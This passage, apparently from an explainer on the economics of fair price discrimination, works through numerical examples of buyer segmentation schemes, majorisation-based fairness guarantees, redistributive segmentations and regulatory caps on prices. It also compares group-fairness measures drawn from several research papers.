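Under majorisation, one surplus vector is at least as good as another if, for every number k, its k worst-off buyers get at least as much in total. Both segmentations are better than the uniform price by this test. Neither is better than the other, because the equal-revenue segmentation gives more in total to the two worst-off buyers, while the proportional one gives more to the three worst-off.

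Some markets have no segmentation that is at least as good as all the others, so Banerjee and colleagues also use an approximate version. A segmentation is within a factor of 2, for example, if no other segmentation gives its worst-off buyers more than twice as much, whatever share of buyers counts as worst-off. A known theorem implies that such a segmentation also achieves at least half the best possible result on every welfare function that meets the four conditions. An intermediary can therefore aim for a fair division without deciding which of these functions is right.

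The outcome with the largest total for buyers can also be more equal. *Persuasion and Welfare* (Doval and Smolin, 2021) describes an online marketplace where 40% of buyers belong to a group with mostly high values and 60% to a group with mostly low values. The platform can tell the seller a buyer's group but not their exact value. If it reveals nothing, the average surplus is 0.6 in the high group and 0.2 in the low group. One segmentation raises these to 0.8 and 0.4, which is the best possible result for the high group. Another raises them to 0.7 and 0.6, which is more equal and gives buyers a larger total.

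### Why the best total can be far from fair

Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any fixed factor, however large, there is a market where no buyer-optimal segmentation stays within that factor.

The proof uses a market with buyer values of 1, N and N + 1, where N can be as large as needed. If N is 10, the market could have 99 buyers with value 1, 101 with value 10 and 1,010 with value 11. The seller earns 11,110 by charging everyone either 10 or 11, and less at any other single price.

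In a buyer-optimal segmentation of this market, 10 and 11 must both be among the best prices for the seller in every segment. If one of them were not, the seller could earn more in that segment by charging a different price, and its total profit would rise. So every segment must have ten buyers with value 11 for each buyer with value 10.

The segment with the 99 buyers with value 1 can include at most 11 others at a price of 1, because with a twelfth the seller would earn more by charging 10. So this cheap segment must include one buyer with value 10 and ten with value 11, while all other buyers pay 10.

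The intermediary could instead give all 11 cheap places to buyers with value 10. This would leave so many buyers with value 11 in the other segment that the seller would charge 11 there. To keep the price there at 10, the intermediary would move 110 of the buyers with value 11 to a third segment, where they would pay 11.

| | Buyer-optimal segmentation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers with value 10 who pay 1 | 1 | 11 |
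| Buyers with value 11 who pay 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Buyers with value 11 who pay 11 | 0 | 110 |
| Average surplus, value 10 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Average surplus, value 11 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Total consumer surplus | 1,109 | 999 |
| Total for the 200 worst-off buyers | 9 | 90 |

The alternative lowers total consumer surplus by about 10% but gives the 200 worst-off buyers ten times as much. When N is 100, it lowers the total by only 1% and gives the worst-off buyers a hundred times as much. This ratio grows with N, so no fixed number bounds it in every market.

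The example also shows that monotonicity is a weak test of fairness. The buyer-optimal segmentation is monotone even though buyers with value 10 get almost nothing, while the alternative is not monotone because those buyers get slightly more than buyers with value 11.

This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how often real markets resemble it. The proof rules out a general guarantee only for segmentations that maximize the buyers' total. Other segmentations can stay within a fixed factor, but in some related problems this is impossible. *Majorized Bayesian Persuasion and Fair Selection* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2024) studies how much to reveal about candidates to someone who always picks the one who looks best, as in hiring. It proves that no way of revealing information stays within a fixed factor for every set of candidates.

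### Does a low value mean need?

Majorisation favours buyers who gain little, however much they value the product. Augias and colleagues go further by giving more weight to buyers with low values, arguing that these buyers are often poorer.

This argument depends on why people's values differ. A buyer's value for a good reflects both how much they would benefit from it and how much money matters to them. Suppose one buyer would pay $2 for a good and another would pay $10. If they would benefit equally but a dollar matters five times as much to the first, a $1 discount helps the first buyer five times as much. If a dollar matters equally to both and the second likes the good more, the discount helps them equally.

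Augias and colleagues show that favouring buyers with low values is justified when an extra dollar matters less, on average, to buyers with higher values. This holds, for example, if those buyers tend to be richer and an extra dollar matters less to richer people.

Whether a fairer division is worth a smaller total for buyers depends on how much less a dollar counts when it goes to a buyer with a higher value. In one example, the values are 1, 2 and 3, and the most equal division that gives buyers the largest total is not the best one for buyers with value 2. For every extra dollar these buyers get beyond that division, buyers with value 3 lose four. The change makes sense only if a dollar for a buyer with value 2 counts more than four times as much as a dollar for a buyer with value 3.

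Buyers can also value the same thing differently because of taste. Duke Computer Science's *New Research with Machine Learning Tools Helps Determine "Fair Price Discrimination"* gives the example of museum tickets, which people who love art will pay more for. A student who loves art may value a ticket more than a rich person who finds museums dull. Giving extra weight to low values would then favour the rich person.

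Measures that use buyers' surplus but not their values have the same problem. Someone who values a museum ticket at $1 can gain at most $1 from it, so a small gain may reflect little interest in the museum rather than hardship.

A buyer may also have a low value because they have a better alternative. Suppose a poor person without a car would pay up to $6 for a medicine at the only pharmacy nearby. A richer person would pay $10 if necessary but can easily drive to another pharmacy that charges $4. The local pharmacy can charge the richer person no more than about $4, so the richer person has the lower value there. Favouring buyers with low values would then help the richer person. Staples' online discounts for customers near rival shops may have favoured richer customers in this way.

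*The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (Tekdir, 2026) models two competing sellers. Each has some captive buyers, who can buy only from that seller, while other buyers can choose between the two. For any given combined profit of the sellers, buyers as a whole do worst when the segmentation perfectly separates captive buyers from the rest.

An intermediary that wanted to favour people in need would therefore have to know something about them besides how much they would pay, such as their income. Augias and colleagues cite student discounts and food stamps for low-income households as examples of price discrimination that people have justified by whom it helps. Both depend on a person's status or income, not on a prediction of how much they would pay.

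## Can the gains be shared more evenly?

No buyer-optimal segmentation can guarantee a fair division in every market, so a guarantee that covers every market must reduce buyers' total gain in some of them. Banerjee and colleagues designed a segmentation that provides such a guarantee by protecting buyers who gain little. Augias and colleagues instead favour buyers with low values. In the market with values of 1, 2, 5 and 6, the two approaches help different buyers, and both can leave the seller with more than it earns from the uniform price.

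### Splitting and matching buyers

Banerjee and colleagues divide buyers into segments that each contain only two values, in proportions that let the seller earn the same by charging either one. They assume the seller charges the lower value. The lower-value buyers, called "givers", bring the price down but gain nothing, while the higher-value "takers" pay the lower price and keep the difference.

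If a segment has G givers with value v and T takers with value w, the two prices earn the same when

T × (w − v) = G × v

The left side is the takers' total gain, which is also what the seller forgoes by not charging w. The right side is what the seller earns from the givers. So each giver raises the takers' total gain by exactly the giver's own value, whoever the takers are.

Any buyer could be a giver or a taker, so the scheme randomly makes half the buyers at each value givers and the other half takers. It then finds the lowest value with unmatched givers and the lowest value above that with unmatched takers, and groups as many of these buyers together as the equation allows. It repeats this until no such pair of values is left. The seller learns each remaining buyer's exact value and charges that full amount.

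The table shows the result for 360 buyers, 90 with each value, so each value has 45 givers and 45 takers.

| Givers | Takers | Price | Gain per taker | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 with value 1 | 45 with value 2 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| 45 with value 2 | 30 with value 5 | 2 | 3 | 90 |
| 9 with value 5 | 45 with value 6 | 5 | 1 | 45 |

The leftover buyers are 45 with value 1, 51 with value 5 and 45 with value 6. The 45 with value 1 were takers, but they had no one to take from because no buyer has a lower value. The surplus vector is (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5), and the seller earns 3 per buyer, compared with 2.5 at the uniform price.

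### Where the factor of 8 comes from

To show how good this is, Banerjee and colleagues first find an upper limit on the surplus that any segmentation could give to buyers with values up to some level. Removing higher-value buyers from a segment never raises the seller's best price, so the remaining buyers lose nothing. The seller then earns at least the revenue from the best single price for this smaller group. The group's surplus is therefore at most its total value minus that revenue.

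Three buyers with values of 1, 2 and 5 have a total value of 8. The best single price earns the seller 5, which leaves at most 3 for the buyers. The matching step gives them half of that, 1.5. The two buyers with values up to 2 also receive half of their maximum, 0.5 out of 1. With the fourth buyer included, the group receives 2 out of a possible 4.

Matching gives half the limit here and always gives at least a quarter. Consider the moment when the scheme is about to use takers with values above the chosen level, and let v be the lowest value that still has unmatched givers. Two things are then true:

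- The scheme has matched every giver with a value below v, and these are half of the buyers there. The takers' gains are at least half of those buyers' total value.
- The scheme has also matched every taker with a value between v and the chosen level, at a price of v or less. The takers' gains are at least half of what all the buyers in that range would gain at a price of v.

Before halving, the two amounts add up to at least the limit, so the larger is at least half the limit. The takers' gains are at least half the larger amount, and so at least a quarter of the limit.

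This guarantee covers the buyers with the lowest values, but majorisation concerns those with the smallest gains. The two groups differ in the example, where buyers with value 6 gain less than buyers with value 5. The rest of the scheme deals with this mismatch in three steps.

The scheme first calculates a target by ironing, which averages the gains wherever a higher value has a smaller gain. The average gains of 1 and 0.5 for values 5 and 6 become 0.75 each, so the target is (0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75). Next, a smoothing step helps buyers who get less than half their target by moving givers to them from segments where takers get more than theirs. This works because a giver adds the same amount to any taker's gain. Nobody in the example is below half, so this step changes nothing. Finally, the scheme cuts everyone to exactly half the target by revealing some takers' values to the seller.

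The final surplus vector is (0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.375). Halving the target doubles the factor from 4 to 8, and by the majorisation theorem this holds for every welfare function that meets the four conditions. Everyone buys, and buyers with higher values never gain less on average than buyers with lower values.

This is a poor result for buyers as a group, because their average surplus is 0.25, the same as with the uniform price. The seller earns 3.25 and takes all of the 0.75 that segmentation adds to total surplus. The surplus of buyers with value 6 falls from 1 to 0.375.

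The last cut helps only the seller. An intermediary could skip it and still keep the factor of 8, since every buyer would gain at least as much as with the cut. It would give up only the rule that gains never fall as values rise. In the example, skipping the cut leaves buyers with gains of (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5).

### When the guarantee matters

The scheme looks better in the earlier market, which has 99 buyers with value 1, 101 with value 10 and 1,010 with value 11. There, the buyer-optimal segmentation leaves buyers with value 10 almost nothing.

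| | Buyer-optimal | After matching | After the final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surplus, value 10 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Average surplus, value 11 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Total consumer surplus | 1,109 | 554.5 | 277 |
| Total for the 200 worst-off buyers | 9 | 49.5 | 25 |

Even after the final cut, the 200 worst-off buyers get nearly three times as much as they do in the buyer-optimal segmentation, but buyers as a group lose three-quarters of their total gain. If the buyers' values were 1, 100 and 101, the worst-off would do far worse still under the buyer-optimal segmentation, though the scheme would stay within its factor of 8.

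No scheme can guarantee a factor below 1.5. Banerjee and colleagues prove this with a market that has roughly 100 buyers with value 1.01 and 100 with value 2.01 for each buyer with value 1. Each buyer with value 1 can hold the price at 1 for about 100 others, and buyers with value 1.01 can gain only by being among those others. But each one included reduces the high-value buyers' total gain by about 2, because that buyer takes a place worth about 1 to a high-value buyer and can no longer hold the price at 1.01 for another high-value buyer.

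If all the places go to buyers with value 1.01, these worst-off buyers gain as much as they can, but the total gain is tiny. If they get half the places, the total is as large as possible, but they gain only half of their maximum. The best compromise gives them two-thirds of the places. Their gain and the total are then each two-thirds of the maximum, or within a factor of 1.5 of it. The best factor that a scheme can guarantee in every market is therefore between 1.5 and 8.

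Guaranteeing any fixed factor is unusual for problems like this. In the hiring problem, Banerjee and colleagues could guarantee only a factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the best and worst candidates' quality. They point out that pricing involves one unknown number, the buyer's value, while hiring involves one for each candidate.

### Favouring buyers with low values

Augias and colleagues call a welfare function redistributive if a price cut is worth at least as much when it goes to a buyer with a lower value. Their main result describes the segmentations that are best under at least one such function. Two kinds of change count as improvements under every redistributive function: moving a buyer to a cheaper segment, and swapping a low-value buyer in an expensive segment with a higher-value buyer in a cheaper one. Segmentation A is better than segmentation B under every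 redistributive function exactly when a series of these changes turns B into A.

Swaps can greatly improve the equal-revenue segmentation of 180 buyers from the earlier table. Fifteen buyers with value 5 change places with the 15 buyers with value 6 who pay 1, and ten more buyers with value 5 change places with the ten buyers with value 6 who pay 2.

| Price | Equal-revenue: buyers with values 1, 2, 5, 6 | After the swaps: buyers with values 1, 2, 5, 6 |
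|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45, 27, 3, 15 | 45, 27, 18, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 18, 2, 10 | 0, 18, 12, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 40, 20 | 0, 0, 15, 45 |

The seller still earns 450, and its prices are still optimal. Buyers still get 180 in total, so the segmentation remains buyer-optimal. But the average surplus of buyers with value 5 rises from 0.4 to 2.4, while that of buyers with value 6 falls from 3 to 1, the same as at the uniform price.

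Augias and colleagues call a segmentation saturated if no more buyers can be swapped between segments or moved to a cheaper one without giving the seller a reason to raise a price. They prove that every saturated segmentation is optimal under some redistributive function, and that any segmentation that is optimal under a strictly redistributive function is saturated. In a saturated segmentation, prices also rise with buyers' values in a weak sense, because the highest value in a cheaper segment never exceeds the highest value in a more expensive one.

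Some buyers with higher values can still pay less than buyers with lower ones. After the swaps, 18 buyers with value 5 pay 1 while 18 buyers with value 2 pay 2. A designer who cares enough about buyers with low values would go further and use what Augias and colleagues call the greedy redistributive algorithm. It puts all the buyers with the lowest value in a segment, then adds buyers in increasing order of value for as long as the seller would keep the price at the lowest value. When no more fit, it starts a new segment with the remaining buyers.

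In the example, the cheapest segment contains all 45 buyers with value 1 and all 45 with value 2, and the seller earns 90 by charging either 1 or 2. Adding one buyer with value 5 would make 2 the better price, so the algorithm starts a new segment. That segment contains all the buyers with values 5 and 6, at a price of 5. The surplus vector for values 1, 2, 5 and 6 is (0, 1, 0, 1), and the seller earns 3 per buyer.

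Buyers with value 2 now do as well as they can. Compared with the segmentation after the swaps, they gain 18 in total, buyers with value 5 lose 108, and the seller gains the other 90. The change is worthwhile only if an extra dollar counts more than six times as much for a buyer with value 2 as for one with value 5. The greedy rule is best for any number of buyers at each of these four values only if a dollar also counts more than three times as much at value 5 as at value 6.

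Augias and colleagues show that no designer who cares only about how much each buyer gains, and gives less weight to each further dollar of gain, can justify the greedy rule in every market. Justifying it requires weights that depend on buyers' values, so the rule is fair only to the extent that buyers with low values are poor.

The seller's extra profit, which they call a redistributive rent, arises because separating high-value buyers from low-value ones helps the seller charge the high-value buyers more. The greedy rule avoids this rent only when two segments are enough, one priced at the lowest value that includes everyone the uniform price shuts out, and one at the uniform price. In the example, the seller would charge 2 in a segment that had all the buyers with values 1 and 2 and enough buyers with value 5 to make prices of 1 and 5 equally profitable.

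Some buyers can also end up worse off than at the uniform price. If 30 buyers value a good at 1, 40 at 2 and 30 at 3, the uniform price is 2, but the greedy rule charges 3 to ten of the buyers who value it at 3.

### The schemes compared

The table lists the schemes for the market with values 1, 2, 5 and 6. Buyers with value 1 gain nothing under any scheme. For a group of four buyers, one with each value, the last two columns give the total surplus of the worst-off two and the worst-off three. The "mixed" row uses the equal-revenue segmentation for a random 35% of buyers and the segmentation after the swaps for the rest.

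| Scheme | Value 2 | Value 5 | Value 6 | Average surplus | Seller's revenue | Worst-off two | Worst-off three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact values revealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal-revenue | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Proportional | 0.14 | 1.43 | 2.43 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.14 | 1.57 |
| Equal-revenue after swaps | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
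| Mixed | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Greedy redistributive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Split-and-match, no final cut | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Split-and-match, complete | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

By majorisation, the mixed scheme is at least as good as every other scheme in the table. It also gives buyers the largest possible total gain, and buyers with higher values never gain less than those with lower values. So in this market, fairness among buyers need not reduce their total gain much. A scheme aimed only at helping the worst-off two could raise their total from 0.6 to 0.86, but it would lower the total for all buyers.

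In this market, split-and-match gives up half to three-quarters of the buyers' best total for a guarantee that isn't needed. Its advantage is that nobody has to check whether a market is difficult. An intermediary that knows the mix of values could instead compare segmentations for its own market and use split-and-match only for difficult markets, such as the one with values 1, 10 and 11.

Under the greedy rule, buyers with value 5 gain nothing. The rule therefore does badly by majorisation, because the worst-off two get nothing while other schemes give them something, and no fixed factor can make up the difference. However, it treats buyers with the same value most alike. Everyone with value 5 pays 5, whereas after the swaps some pay 1, some pay 2 and some pay 5. In general, the greedy rule separates buyers with the same value only at the boundary between segments.

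### Can a regulator enforce a fair division?

A seller that used buyers' exact values would earn 3.5, more than with any of the fairer schemes. A regulator would therefore have to prevent this, probably without seeing how the seller divides buyers. Augias and colleagues suggest monitoring how many buyers pay each price and punishing sellers that depart from a target distribution. They note that websites such as Keepa already track prices on Amazon.

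Their proof that this can work starts from a segmentation in which everyone buys, so the seller's revenue is the sum of the prices paid. Another segmentation with the same distribution of prices cannot sell to more people, so it cannot earn more. The seller therefore gains nothing from a deviation that the regulator cannot see. This holds for any segmentation in which everyone buys, including split-and-match.

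But the seller may also lose nothing from such a deviation. Before and after the swaps, 90 buyers pay 1, 30 pay 2 and 60 pay 5, and the seller earns 450. A regulator that saw only prices could not tell a segmentation that gives buyers with value 6 an average surplus of 3 from one that gives them a surplus of 1. The regulator can remove the seller's reason to cheat, but still has to rely on the seller to choose the fairer of two equally profitable options.

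The greedy segmentation does not have this problem in the example. If 90 buyers pay 1, 90 pay 5 and everyone buys, all the buyers with values 1 and 2 must be paying 1, because they would not buy at 5.

The regulator would also need to know the mix of buyers' values to set the target, and a penalty larger than the extra profit the seller could make by using exact values. For 180 buyers, that extra profit is 180 over the buyer-optimal schemes, 90 over the greedy rule and 45 over complete split-and-match. Schemes that leave the seller more profit are therefore easier to enforce.

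### Simpler rules on prices

A regulator could also require prices to stay within a range. Munagala, Shen and Xu (2024), in *The Limits of Interval-Regulated Price Discrimination*, study a platform that sends signals to a seller so that the seller's best price always falls inside the range. They prove that whenever such signals exist, some segmentation of buyers leaves the seller with no more than it earns from the uniform price and gives buyers all the remaining gains that the range allows.

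In one example, 30 buyers value a good at 1, 20 at 4, 20 at 5 and 30 at 10, and the uniform price is 10. If prices must lie between 4 and 5, the best segmentation for buyers gives them a total gain of 180, compared with 210 when any price is allowed. Nobody pays 10 any more, but buyers who value the good at 1 cannot buy, and those who value it at 10 get 170 of the 180. So a rule that brings prices closer together can still leave gains very uneven.

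Munagala and colleagues also consider platforms that can force sellers to price within the range. In the example, the seller would then charge everyone 4, and buyers would get 200. Buyers can do better because the seller no longer has the option of charging 10.

Another option is to regulate only the cheapest version of a product. *Inequality-Aware Regulation* (Mäkimattila, 2026) models a firm that sells a product in several qualities and knows its costs better than the regulator does. If the regulator gives more weight to buyers who value the product less, its best policy is to require affordable basic options and leave the firm free to design and price the premium ones. New York's Affordable Broadband Act roughly does this by requiring internet providers to sell an affordable basic service while letting them price faster ones flexibly.

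Because the firm profits from premium buyers, a regulator can require it to sell the basic option at a low price. The regulator must keep the quality of that option fairly low, or buyers who would pay for better quality would switch to it. A demanding rule could also drive a high-cost firm out of the market. Premium buyers still do better than they would without regulation, because they could choose the basic option, which limits what the firm can charge them.

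This is second-degree price discrimination, so nobody has to predict an individual buyer's value. But the policy relies on low values reflecting limited means. Mäkimattila finds that requiring a subsidised premium option can be better if high values reflect need.

### What a platform would need to know and want

Split-and-match and the redistributive schemes, like the buyer-optimal segmentation, require a platform to know every buyer's exact value and the overall mix of values. The platform would also have to commit to its rules in advance and explain them to the seller, who works out the best price from what each signal means.

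A platform's choice of scheme would depend on how it earns its money. With a flat fee per sale, it has no reason to prefer a fair segmentation to an unfair one. With a commission of 10% of revenue, it would earn 45 from the 180 buyers under a buyer-optimal segmentation, 54 under the greedy rule, 58.50 under complete split-and-match and 63 if it revealed exact values. Among the fair schemes, it would earn the most from the one that benefits buyers least overall.

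Buyers may also leave the segments the platform assigns them. Kuang and colleagues prove that if buyers can choose their own segments and none wants to move, the seller earns the same as it would from the uniform price. In the example, the seller earns more than that under both the greedy rule and split-and-match, so some buyers would want to move. Under the greedy rule, a buyer with value 5 who moved to the cheaper segment would raise its price from 1 to 2 and still gain 3. After the swaps, no buyer gains by moving. For example, a buyer with value 6 who joined the cheapest segment would raise its price to 5, which they already pay.

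## When is a price unfair between groups of buyers?

The schemes in the last two sections divide gains among buyers with different values, but many complaints about prices concern social groups, such as women and men or black and white customers. Groups A and B from the earlier pricing example can stand for two such groups. Values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in A and from 0 to 6 in B, and the good costs nothing to supply. At the most profitable separate prices, 5 for A and 3 for B, half of each group buys. At the most profitable uniform price, 3.75, 62.5% of A buys but only 37.5% of B. So the seller cannot offer the groups both equal prices and equal access.

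### Four kinds of equality

In *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) define four kinds of fairness between groups. They assume the seller knows how buyers' values for the product are distributed in each group and sets one price per group.

- **Price fairness** means that both groups face the same price. New York's 2020 ban on charging women and men different prices follows this idea.
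- **Demand fairness** means that the same share of each group buys. It suits goods such as college places and health care, where access matters most.
- **Surplus fairness** means that the average consumer surplus is the same in each group, counting non-buyers.
- **Fairness among non-buyers** means that the people who do not buy have the same average value in each group. The reasoning is that someone who would have paid a lot loses more by going without.

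The table compares three pairs of prices for groups A and B. The last column has the most profitable prices that give both groups the same average surplus. Profit and total surplus are for one buyer from each group.

| | Separate prices | Uniform price | Equal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for A | 5 | 3.75 | 5.56 |
| Price for B | 3 | 3.75 | 2.56 |
| Share of A that buys | 50% | 62.5% | 44.4% |
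| Share of B that buys | 50% | 37.5% | 57.3% |
| Average surplus in A | 1.25 | 1.95 | 0.98 |
| Average surplus in B | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Average value of non-buyers in A | 2.5 | 1.875 | 2.78 |
| Average value of non-buyers in B | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.28 |
| Profit | 4 | 3.75 | 3.94 |
| Total surplus | 6 | 6.125 | 5.90 |

Separate prices achieve only demand fairness. The uniform price achieves price fairness and fairness among non-buyers, but it gives group A more than four times as much surplus as group B. Equalising surplus requires a larger price gap than the seller would choose.

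Cohen and colleagues prove that no prices can meet all four goals unless the groups have the same average value. In any group, the average value is the sum of three parts:

average value = (share who do not buy × their average value) + average surplus + (price × share who buy)

At a price of 3.75, the parts for group A are 0.70, 1.95 and 2.34, which add up to 5 after rounding. For group B they are 1.17, 0.42 and 1.41, which add up to 3. If the groups had the same price, share of buyers, average surplus and average value among non-buyers, all three parts would match, and so would the totals. The totals differ, so at least one of the four must differ.

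Usually, even two of the goals can't be met at once. When values are spread evenly from zero, as in A and B, only price fairness and fairness among non-buyers can be met together. When values follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few very high ones, no two of the goals can be met together at any price above zero. A regulator therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most for a particular good.

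### Small and large doses

A rule could also narrow a gap without closing it. Cohen and colleagues measure how strict such a rule is by the share of the original gap it removes, from 0 to 100%. They find that removing a small share of a price gap raises total surplus, but removing a large share can lower it by leading the seller to stop selling to one group.

If values in group B ran only from 0 to 2, the seller would charge group A 5 and group B 1, a gap of 4. The table shows what happens when a rule limits the gap to 2 or to 1.

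| | No limit | Gap of at most 2 | Gap of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for A | 5 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Price for B | 1 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Share of A that buys | 50% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Share of B that buys | 50% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Profit | 3 | 2.67 | 2.5 |
| Consumer surplus | 1.5 | 2.33 | 1.25 |
| Total surplus | 4.5 | 5 | 3.75 |

With a limit of 2, total surplus rises from 4.5 to 5, although group B loses because its price goes up. With a limit of 1, the seller could keep both groups by charging 2.5 and 1.5, which would earn it 2.25. It earns more, 2.5, by charging A its old price and offering B a price that nobody in B can pay. The seller and the buyers are then both worse off than with no rule.

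For groups like these, the largest dose the seller will accept before abandoning the low-value group is

√(1 + (n × H) / (m × L)) × (L − c) / (H − L)

where L and H are the highest values in the low-value and high-value groups, n and m are the groups' sizes, and c is the cost of the good. In this example the formula gives 61%. In the original example, where B's values ran up to 6, the result is more than 100%, so the seller keeps both groups even when it must charge them the same. The danger is greatest when the low-value group is small or much less willing to pay.

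A rule that limits the gap between the groups' average non-buyer values makes this harder. The average for group B cannot exceed 1 at any price, so the seller cannot satisfy the rule by pricing B out of the market and has to cut A's price. If the averages could differ by at most 0.5, the seller would charge A 2.5 and B 1.5, and total surplus would be 5.13. Cohen and colleagues find that this kind of rule always raises total surplus when values are spread evenly. It can still leave the low-value group with no buyers, so it is a strange measure of fairness to that group.

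In the paper's main model, any amount of demand fairness or surplus fairness reduces total surplus. In the original example, requiring equal shares has no effect on total surplus only because the good is free to supply. If it cost 2 to supply, the seller would charge A 6 and B 4, and a smaller share of B than of A would buy. The table compares a rule requiring equal shares with a rule requiring that at least 37.5% of group B be able to buy.

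| | No rule | Equal shares | Minimum share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for A | 6 | 6.25 | 6 |
| Price for B | 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Share of A that buys | 40% | 37.5% | 40% |
| Share of B that buys | 33.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Profit | 2.267 | 2.250 | 2.256 |
| Consumer surplus | 1.133 | 1.125 | 1.222 |
| Total surplus | 3.400 | 3.375 | 3.478 |

The equal-shares rule does little harm here, but it closes the gap partly by raising A's price, which helps nobody in B. A minimum share gives B the same price as equal shares does without raising A's, so the buyers and the seller both do better. This approach helps the worst-off group instead of closing the gap. Elmachtoub and colleagues call it Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, and compare it with price caps on insulin and limits on rent increases.

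With straight-line demand, the benefit of a little price fairness, which Cohen and colleagues call surprising, is close to Pigou's result that separate prices lower total surplus when both groups buy at the uniform price. In their computer tests of three other demand formulas, small amounts of price fairness still raised total surplus and small amounts of surplus fairness still lowered it. Demand fairness could raise or lower it under one of the formulas. Conclusions of this kind depend partly on the formula, as Miravete warned about the older research.

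All of these results assume the seller already knows each group's demand. *Fairness-Aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* studies a seller that has to learn demand while keeping its prices to the two groups close together. The revenue the seller loses while learning grows at least in proportion to T^(4/5), where T is the number of selling periods, so halving the average loss per period takes about 32 times as many periods.

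### Which equality suits which good?

A regulator would struggle to check surplus fairness, because sales records show who bought at which price but not how much more they would have paid. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, therefore define their fairness measures mostly in terms of what a seller can observe, such as prices and purchases. They also allow prices to depend on many features of each buyer, not just the buyer's group.

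When prices depend on many features, fairness between groups can mean that the groups pay the same price on average, or that they face the same distribution of prices. It can also mean that two people who differ only in their group get the same price, which Kallus and Zhou call conditional parity. Conditional parity does not guarantee equal averages. If a shop charges more in city centres, and one ethnic group mostly lives there, neighbours pay the same price whatever their ethnicity, but that group pays more on average.

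They match the measures to types of market:

- For ordinary consumer goods, they favour equal average prices, since there is usually no difference in cost to justify a gap.
- For loans and insurance, they favour conditional parity, along with prices that reflect each customer's risk, because some customers cost more to serve.
- For goods such as vaccines, they care more about how many people get the good, especially people on low incomes, than about equal prices.

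Kallus and Zhou's vaccine example uses a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would pay a randomly chosen price, between 100 and 1,000 kronor, for protection against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection. They estimate that 24.2% of people on low incomes would get the vaccine at the most profitable uniform price, and 27.5% with personalised prices. Personalised prices would also raise revenue by about 2%. In this case they would improve access for poorer people, even though they would fail a test of price fairness.

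The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because people answered a question about a hypothetical price and did not have to pay. The study also estimates that separate prices for richer and poorer people would earn 10% less than a uniform price. That cannot be right if the seller chooses the prices that earn the most, because it could always charge both groups the uniform price.

Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern when they simulated personalised interest rates with data from a microlender that had randomised its rates. Under the personalised rates, more women and more people on low incomes borrowed than under the best single rate, and fewer people on higher incomes did.

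### Caps on the range of prices

A simpler rule would ignore groups and limit how far apart a seller's prices can be. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, has discussed limiting the difference between what firms charge new and long-standing customers. *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares a cap on the difference between a seller's highest and lowest prices with a cap on the ratio of those prices after subtracting the cost of the good from each.

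In their model, the seller knows exactly how much every buyer would pay. Under either cap, it sets a lowest and a highest price. Buyers whose values fall between the two pay their full value. Buyers with higher values pay the highest price and keep the difference, and buyers with lower values don't buy. The table applies this to a market where buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the good costs the seller nothing. Amounts are per buyer.

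| | No cap | Difference of at most 4 | Ratio of at most 1.53 | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 0 | 3 | 4.58 | 5 |
| Highest price | 10 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Profit | 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Consumer surplus | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Total surplus | 5 | 4.55 | 3.95 | 3.75 |

Xu and colleagues prove that, for many common patterns of demand, tightening either cap raises consumer surplus but lowers profit and total surplus. They also prove that a cap on the difference is more efficient than a cap on the ratio. In the table, both caps give buyers 0.45, but the ratio cap leads the seller to raise its lowest price much further, which excludes more people. The ratio cap is more practical in that a regulator could apply the same ratio to chewing gum and to cars.

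A tighter limit on prices raises total surplus in the work of Cohen and colleagues but lowers it here. Their seller knows only which group a buyer belongs to, so it prices out many buyers even without a limit, and moving the groups' prices closer together can reduce the surplus lost this way. The seller here knows every buyer's value and prices out nobody until a limit makes it stop offering low prices.

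A cap has two weaknesses as a fairness rule. Only the buyers who value the good most gain from it, so in this example all of the 0.45 goes to people who value the good at more than 7. And since the cap is the same for every group, a seller could still charge most of one group 7 and most of another 3.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

The obvious rule against group discrimination forbids sellers from using a protected characteristic to set prices. Using one is called disparate treatment. A pricing rule that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others has a disparate impact, whatever the seller intended.

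A seller can obey a ban on disparate treatment and still charge groups different prices through proxies. Suppose it deletes group membership from its data on groups A and B but keeps postcodes, and 90% of A live in the north of a city while 90% of B live in the south. Its best prices are then 4.69 in the north and 3.13 in the south, so group A faces an average price of 4.53 and group B 3.28. Deleting group membership cuts the gap from 2 to 1.25, but with enough other features the seller could bring it most of the way back to 2.

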